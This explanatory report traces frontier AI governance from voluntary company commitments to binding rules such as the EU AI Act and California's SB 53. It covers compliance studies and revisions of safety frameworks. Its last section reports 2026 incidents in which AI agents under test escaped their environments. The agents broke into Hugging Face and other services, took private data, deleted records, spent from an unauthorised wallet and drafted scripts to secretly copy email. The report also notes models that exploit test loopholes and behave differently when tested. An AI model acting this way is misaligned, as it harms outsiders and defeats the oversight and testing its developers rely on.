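# From voluntary commitments to binding rules for frontier AI, and who is consulted on them

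## What separates a voluntary commitment from a binding rule?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and translating, unlike software built for one job. A company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a frontier developer. The skills that make these models useful may also help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Since 2023, governments on both sides of the Atlantic have tried to manage such dangers, mostly by asking companies for voluntary commitments, though some governments have begun to replace those commitments with laws.

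A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce, with a penalty for breach. Both now apply to safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The big developers began writing these frameworks of their own accord, and in 2024 they promised governments that they would publish them. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

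The main dates so far:

- July 2023: seven American companies make eight voluntary commitments to the White House.
- May 2024: sixteen companies from several countries agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul.
- August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply under the European Union's AI Act, on the timeline in a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).
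- January 2026: California's SB 53 takes effect, three months after the governor signed it, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) had set out.
- September 2026: President Trump and executives of six technology companies sign a one-page voluntary agreement on controls and audits (the Accord).

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

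The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in July 2023. The companies promised to red-team their new models, which means attacking them, or asking outsiders to, to find out what harm they can do. They also promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned, which a thief could copy), and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments concerned public trust. The companies would develop ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what each new model can and cannot do, research societal risks such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

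The scope was narrower than the list suggests. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, the commitments included no promise to test a new model that only equalled GPT-4. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the White House then changed the comparison to the signatory's own best model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). This extended the testing commitment to companies whose models trailed the industry leaders'. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

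Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had promised to red-team their models but had not explained how the results would affect decisions to release them. An Associated Press reporter pointed out in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

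The Seoul commitments of May 2024 partly close the gap between testing a model and deciding what to do about the results. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, required each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk the company would consider intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company chose them. The company would check its models against these thresholds before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

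That is a far stronger promise than anything in the 2023 list, but it is weaker than it appears because each company sets its own thresholds. The company should take "input from trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, but no one outside it has to approve the thresholds. Signatories may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. More companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to February 2025, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the total at twenty.

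### One promise at five points on the range

The table lists five instruments governments can choose from, starting with the one that leaves a company the most freedom.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company | Criticism, perhaps; the company can also rewrite the policy |
| Promise to a government | The company and officials | Nobody with a duty to do so | Embarrassment |
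| Code of practice backed by law (EU) | Companies, experts and others, convened by the EU's AI Office | The European Commission and the AI Office | The company must show that it meets the law in some other way, or face a fine |
| Disclosure duty (California) | Legislators write the duty, the company writes the safety framework | The state's Attorney General | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
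| Prior approval (proposed) | Legislators and an agency | The agency, before release | The company may not release the model |

Take a simple promise, to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and follow it down the table.

Suppose a company voluntarily commits to testing its new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. The company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how hard to look for them, and it can drop the commitment at any time.

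When companies make the same promise to a government, it has an audience and is usually more specific. In the 2023 version, the companies named subjects that red-teaming should cover, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems and a model's capacity to copy itself. In the Seoul version, they added that they would not release a model if testing showed that its risk passed their threshold and they could not reduce it. But nobody is responsible for checking whether they keep the promise. Wang and colleagues note that a company may sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way that outsiders cannot verify, while its signature may give the impression that it is taking significant action.

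A code of practice is a detailed text that companies may sign to show that they meet a legal duty. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, encourages and facilitates the drafting of such codes. They should cover the procedures for assessing and managing "systemic" risks, roughly those that could do harm on a large scale. A company can refuse to sign, but the duty still applies. Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. It may also impose common rules of its own if a code is late or inadequate, which gives companies that want a say in the detail a reason to help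 finish the code.

California chose to require disclosure. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests its models, and must comply with it. By the day it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The law sets no level of safety that a model must meet, so under SB 53 a developer could find a serious danger, report it truthfully and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allowed this.

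A prior approval requirement would set a standard that models must meet before release, or at least give an official the job of applying one. Neither the EU nor California requires prior approval for frontier models. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, the American AI Security Act, comes close. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, extendable by another 30, and release would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. The developer could still release the model if the government missed its deadline, so the bill stops short of a strict licence, which would require the developer to wait for approval. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for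 a similar period of government access, up to 30 days, but makes it voluntary and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

A power to stop a developer differs from a power to approve a model. Another bill, the Frontier Act of July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Prior approval makes the developer wait until the government has reviewed the model, whereas a power of suspension lets the developer carry on and relies on the government to notice the danger and act in time.

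### Five differences that can come apart

The table is not a strict order of severity. A European developer may decline to sign the code, which makes it sound milder than California's disclosure duty, but CSIS find that the EU regime as a whole covers more models and a wider set of harms than any current American state law. Such mismatches arise because "voluntary" and "binding" combine at least five things that can vary independently: whether a company is free to join, whether it is free to leave, how precise the text is, whether outsiders check compliance, and whether a breach brings a penalty.

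The clearest example is outside evaluation, where the voluntary Accord goes further than California's binding law, SB 53. Companies that signed the Accord promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the wording quoted by The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how far third parties took part in their assessments, even if the answer is that they took no part. (Illinois has since approved a law that makes outside evaluation compulsory.) But the Accord is much weaker on enforcement. The National Law Review's commentary *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance.

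Voluntary commitments and binding rules both vary in precision. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the 2023 commitments for deciding whether a company had kept them, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies. That vagueness came from the drafting and had little to do with the commitments being voluntary. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, but they call for thresholds clear enough for someone to tell whether they have been crossed. The Accord has become more precise since September without gaining any legal force. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A statute can also be vague. SB 53 requires a safety framework to describe how the developer "approaches" thresholds and safeguards,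 but leaves the details to the developer.

Freedom to leave is harder to define than freedom to join, because a company rarely needs to leave when it can stay and lower its standard. A signatory to the Seoul commitments may do this if it explains the change publicly. A large developer in California may also do it if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Unlike a Seoul signatory, however, the California developer must have a framework and can be taken to court for breaking the version in force.

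The penalty for breaking a binding rule can be small. Under SB 53, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer in the top class, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A voluntary promise can also carry legal risk. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and a regulator could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. SB 53 also penalises a large developer for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, even if the statement was voluntary, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

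### Whether to legislate, and whom to hear

People debating frontier AI often confuse the question of whether law should follow companies' voluntary commitments with the question of who should be heard while officials and legislators write that law. Someone can want binding rules and still fear that the companies will draft them, or think voluntary commitments are sufficient for now and still want the public to have a say in what the companies promise.

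Turning a voluntary commitment into law does not by itself reduce the companies' influence. CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with AI firms in the weeks before the summit, as one would expect of a voluntary document. But it also finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already does, while more demanding bills failed. In the EU, *Article 56* lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society organisations and academics "may support the process". How much that difference in wording matters depends on how the AI Office runs the drafting.

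Voluntary commitments can also allow for outside involvement. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. This commits them to describing public involvement, but not to having any. The Accord concerns both outside involvement and the move to binding rules. Its signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", referring to steps that the six companies had already accepted.

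## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House have visibly kept some of them, may be keeping others in private, and show little sign of keeping a few. Nobody outside the companies has had enough access to reliably tell which commitments are being kept in private and which aren't being kept. Wang and colleagues scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators covering all eight commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it signed only in July 2024 and so had about five months to publish evidence before the cutoff.

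### What a score of zero means

For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two researchers independently looked for a document in which the company showed that it had done what the indicator describes. They agreed on 76% of the pairs, and the whole group settled the rest. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with an excellent programme for catching employees who try to steal a model could score zero because it kept the programme private for good security reasons.

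The averages differ widely from one commitment to another.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Fourteen companies scored 100%, but eight of them make no audio or image models |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
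| Share information about dangers | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-team new models | 35% | Seven companies showed internal red-teaming; only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
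| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The paper gives two average scores for model weights because it scores Palantir, a software company, inconsistently. The abstract gives 17%, and the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but the results table gives it full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Both figures are low, although secrecy is easier to defend here than for any other commitment. Wang and colleagues respond that at least one company published something on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights.

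The companies promised to report publicly, so a score of zero for public reporting comes closer to a broken promise than a zero on any other 2023 commitment. Every company described what its flagship model could do, which also helps sell the model, but eleven of the sixteen published no safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. Some of those flagship models may have fallen outside the commitments' narrow scope.

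The scores can also overstate a company's compliance, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter about companies' own claims to have complied. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws, but got no point because it did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

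Later evidence also suggests gaps in disclosure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports which subjects appear in 100 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model. Technical subjects appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical subjects often appeared in fewer than half. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they wrote that not all developers provide reporting that is "consistent and sufficient", a finding reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases. Legislators have an interest in stressing the gaps that their own law will fill, but the scores for public reporting support their finding.

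### The record on Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because the promised safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). In November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories still had none, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

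This is the clearest failure in the record, because the promise was specific, had a deadline, and was easy for anyone to check. A few companies signed late and had little time before the summit, but that does not explain why the promise was still unmet nine months later.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies did publish against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accept that some of the shortfall is natural, because those industries have had decades of practice. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve their scores considerably by adopting what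 competitors have already put in writing.

The wording of the frameworks matters more than their total scores in judging whether companies keep their commitments. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development, so a company can keep a promise to consider a pause without pausing. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which is one way a company might discover that it had broken its own rules.

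A company may behave better or worse than the document Stelling and colleagues scored, and there is little evidence about how companies behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review, describes safety frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI developers now use, but rates their effectiveness as uncertain. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and give less attention to harms such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. Few contain explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. Outsiders have done little to assess compliance, partly because most frameworks are recent and companies publish little about how they apply them. There is also no standard external audit.

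*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it often remains unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42 had committed to pay for outside reviews of their compliance. Anthropic's current policy provides for a review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic produced every required report on time without assessing whether the reports' conclusions were right.

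There are also signs that companies have kept their commitments. Many frameworks rest on "if-then" commitments, which require a company to add certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic was one of them, in May 2025. The evidence consists of the companies' own announcements, but because the tests were inconclusive, a company that wanted its framework only for show could easily have said that the threshold was still some way off.

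### How the promises change

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Seven of the twelve developers have published at least two versions of their framework, and someone who reads only the latest version cannot tell what the company used to promise. Companies usually describe what they changed, in a changelog or blog post for example. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the change a reader could learn from those descriptions.

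Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu classed a material change as announced if the company reported in its account that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The change was partially announced if the company named the commitment or its general class there without giving the substance or direction of the change, and silent if it named neither.

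The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. If $M$ is the number of material changes, $P$ the number partially announced and $S$ the number silent, then

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M}, \qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

In a hypothetical example, a company makes 20 material changes to its framework. Its changelog clearly describes 8 of them, such as a move from testing models every three months to every six. It covers another 7 only vaguely, with lines such as "we updated our security commitments", and omits the remaining 5. The strict rate, which counts both vague and omitted changes, is (5 + 7) / 20, or 60%. The lenient rate, which counts only omitted changes, is 5 / 20, or 25%.

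Companies published an account of their changes for eight of the twelve real pairs. The other four were all xAI revisions with no published account, so the rates exclude them. Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight pairs, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The difference comes from changes where the company mentioned only the general area, which make up about a third of the total. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

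Across all twelve pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If they are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs.

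In one of Zhu's examples, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research compared with 2020–2024, such as by doubling the pace. A later version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In another example, OpenAI promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version keeps this only as a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI, and the twelve-item changelog doesn't mention the change.

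The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did much of the coding. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45. Further checks led to more corrections, but Claude models also did the independent readings in those checks. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested. Agreement was lowest on whether a company had announced a change or only partially announced it, a distinction that the strict rate depends on. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's coding. A different coder would probably change the result by a few percentage points but not reverse it.

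Nobody has measured the same thing for corporate policies in other industries, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high. Companies also may not be hiding the changes they leave out, because the people who write changelogs may just prefer to describe what is new. But if a company weakens a commitment and doesn't mention it, an outsider who checks its conduct against only the latest text will correctly conclude that it is keeping its commitments, and won't see that one of them used to be stronger.

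### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic publicly announced the most disputed revision so far, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's first version had served as a model for other companies' safety frameworks. Earlier versions tied stronger safeguards to higher levels of capability. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

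Version 3.0 contains no such general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These now include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have catastrophic risk under control and it needs time to match them. Neither promise applies if a reckless competitor is close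 behind, which is the case people worry about most.

The main reason Anthropic (2026) gave was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the unclear evidence gave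 it a weak case, and it thought government action on AI safety had been slow anyway. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and complained that it had changed requirements when they became inconvenient. The policy's changelog records at least one awkwardly timed change. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of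 users getting round a model's restrictions, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. That may well be right, but the company was the only judge of it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes that no outside body could object to the 2025 revision or demand a justification.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast". Earlier versions of the policy support his first point. A footnote in the original let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this to any case in which another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

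In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they worried less than others about the change, partly because of that footnote and partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They began with a negative view of the new policy but became more positive as they studied it, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than a pledge the company would not follow in practice. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. The new policy keeps existing safeguards in place and commits Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund still thought that dropping the pledge made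 Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also pointed out that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself.

Anthropic's version 3.0 did not breach the company's policy, which allowed for revision. It is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risk stays above the company's threshold, which made no exception for competition. However, signatories may change course if they explain why, and Anthropic did, so an outsider could reasonably call that compliance. On that reading, a company can abandon even the strongest commitment in the Seoul text by publishing its reasons.

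The explanation was also less complete than its length suggests. Zhu found 86 material changes between version 2.2 and version 3.0, of which 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic's account never identified the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, which mark every change in the text, but it did not publish one for this revision, its largest. It has since resumed publishing them. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months.

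Anthropic's main argument supports binding rules more than voluntary ones. If a company can keep a safety promise only when its competitors make the same one, someone has to bind the competitors. Anthropic more or less says this in its policy. It thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether each has made an adequate case for safety. Williams and Freund thought that, by this logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

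### Would companies have done the same without promising?

Public documents can show how much companies disclose and how long their promises last, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a promise changed what a company did, because judging that requires some idea of what the company would have done without it.

The pattern in the White House scores suggests that some of the good behaviour would have happened without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The earlier group had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring closed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first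 group's existing business practices better. If so, a high score is better evidence that a company was among the first to sign than that signing changed its behaviour.

Anthropic offers the most specific evidence on the other side. It says it developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers, to meet its policy's standard for models that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Both claims are plausible, since staff can cite a written requirement when a launch date is close and competitors can copy a published policy. But the claim about the classifiers rests on Anthropic's account of its own motives, and other companies might have written frameworks anyway as their models became more dangerous.

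Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require each company to publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it did for each promise, partly to clarify what it would not have done otherwise. The 2023 commitments had no such requirement. Anthropic did set up a web page that matches its actions to its promises, and the researchers praise it as an example for others. But even with a complete list of actions, readers could not tell which ones the company had already planned.

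## Do the risks of frontier AI justify binding rules?

The companies' uneven record is a reason for binding rules only if the dangers are serious enough. Firms in many industries make promises that nobody enforces, and governments mostly leave them alone. The case for treating frontier AI differently has five premises:

1. The possible harm is severe and hard to reverse.
2. Much of it would fall on people who never agreed to run the risk.
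3. Those people can do little to protect themselves.
4. The developer knows more about the danger than anyone else, including the government.
5. A developer that spends time and money on safety loses ground to competitors that don't.

If all five hold, the usual protections work badly. People who never bought the product can't switch to a safer supplier, courts can't undo irreversible harm by awarding damages, and a careful company loses business by being cautious.

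These are largely empirical claims, and some have much better evidence than others. The conclusion also rests on the moral premise that a government may impose costs on a company to protect people from a risk they never accepted. Few people reject that premise for aircraft or medicines, so most of the dispute is about whether frontier AI is dangerous in a similar way.

### The argument of 2023

The case in this form goes back to July 2023, the month of the White House commitments, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for models that might severely threaten public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. They did not think the models then in use had such dangerous capabilities, but thought the next generation might.

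Developers can't fully predict what a new model will be able to do, a difficulty that the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" calls the unexpected capabilities problem. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills have sometimes appeared suddenly, though researchers dispute how to interpret this. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task. Users can also draw out new skills after release, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine or telling it to reason step by step.

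The deployment safety problem is the difficulty of controlling a model in use. Developers struggle to specify exactly what they want a model to do, and to make it behave that way. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but some users find ways round the training. Often the developer can't tell whether a request is harmful, because the same persuasive writing might serve an advertiser or a propagandist.

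The proliferation problem arises because using a finished model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Because of these problems together, a company could miss a dangerous capability, release the model, and discover the danger only after copies have spread beyond its control. The authors therefore wanted rules to apply during development, at release and afterwards. Rules for sensitive uses, such as policing or power supply, would not cover a criminal using a general-purpose model at home.

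They proposed three building blocks for regulation. First, experts, developers and civil society would write and keep revising safety standards, which could later become law. Second, disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protections would help regulators see how models are developed. Third, to make companies comply, governments could start with voluntary certification, then give an authority the power to impose penalties, and perhaps eventually require a licence to release or even develop a model. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate.

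The EU and California have since adopted parts of this, but not the licensing. SB 53 uses the computing threshold that Anderljung and colleagues mentioned for identifying models larger than any trained by then. They also advised holding back a model if nobody can reduce its severe risks with enough confidence, and the Seoul signatories made a similar promise ten months later.

The evidence has also changed. In 2025, several companies added safeguards as a precaution to stop novices from getting help with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in real cyberattacks. It also finds that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes the problem of unexpected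 capabilities worse than it looked in 2023, since more testing may not help if a model behaves differently during tests.

The 2023 paper is mostly about released models and the people who might misuse them. Much of the trouble in 2026 came from models that companies were still testing or training, with no malicious user involved.

### What AI agents did in 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, for example by browsing the web and running programs. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents got out of the test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and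 13 July they ran code on its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), thinks OpenAI may have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, because an automated grader that fails to detect cheating still gives it a good score.

OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had reached four other services in the same episode, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 30 July 2026). By mid-October its public list had grown to 19 incidents. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, an agent made a purchase with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. OpenAI has notified more than a hundred organisations and expects its review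 of past activity to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

Other companies had similar problems. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all during tests in which models had internet access by mistake. One model read a user's personal information on a third party's system. Another reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third compromised unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth uploaded malicious software that real systems then installed.

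The agents harmed outsiders by exposing private data, destroying some records, spending someone else's money and leaving many organisations to work out what had happened. The Romanian outlet Gândul, relaying the BBC in *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, also reports at least 53 cases in which an agent moved an image from a ChatGPT user's activity somewhere it did not belong.

But none of these accounts mentions a death, an injury or damage to physical infrastructure. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face intrusion had not affected its own customers' data, and that the information its agents took from American government websites was already public. Some of the disclosed incidents did no damage. In one, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

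Nobody outside the companies knows how common such incidents are. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure covers incidents that OpenAI reported to the state, not all of which were necessarily attacks on outsiders. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has yet ruled on the state's claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

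The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day across the industry in the 30 days to 7 August, above an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. These counts also depend on how much attention people pay to incidents, and the Hugging Face story broke in the middle of that 30-day period.

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, eight days after it ended. By OpenAI's account, it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. By either account, OpenAI did not notice for days that its agents were attacking another company.

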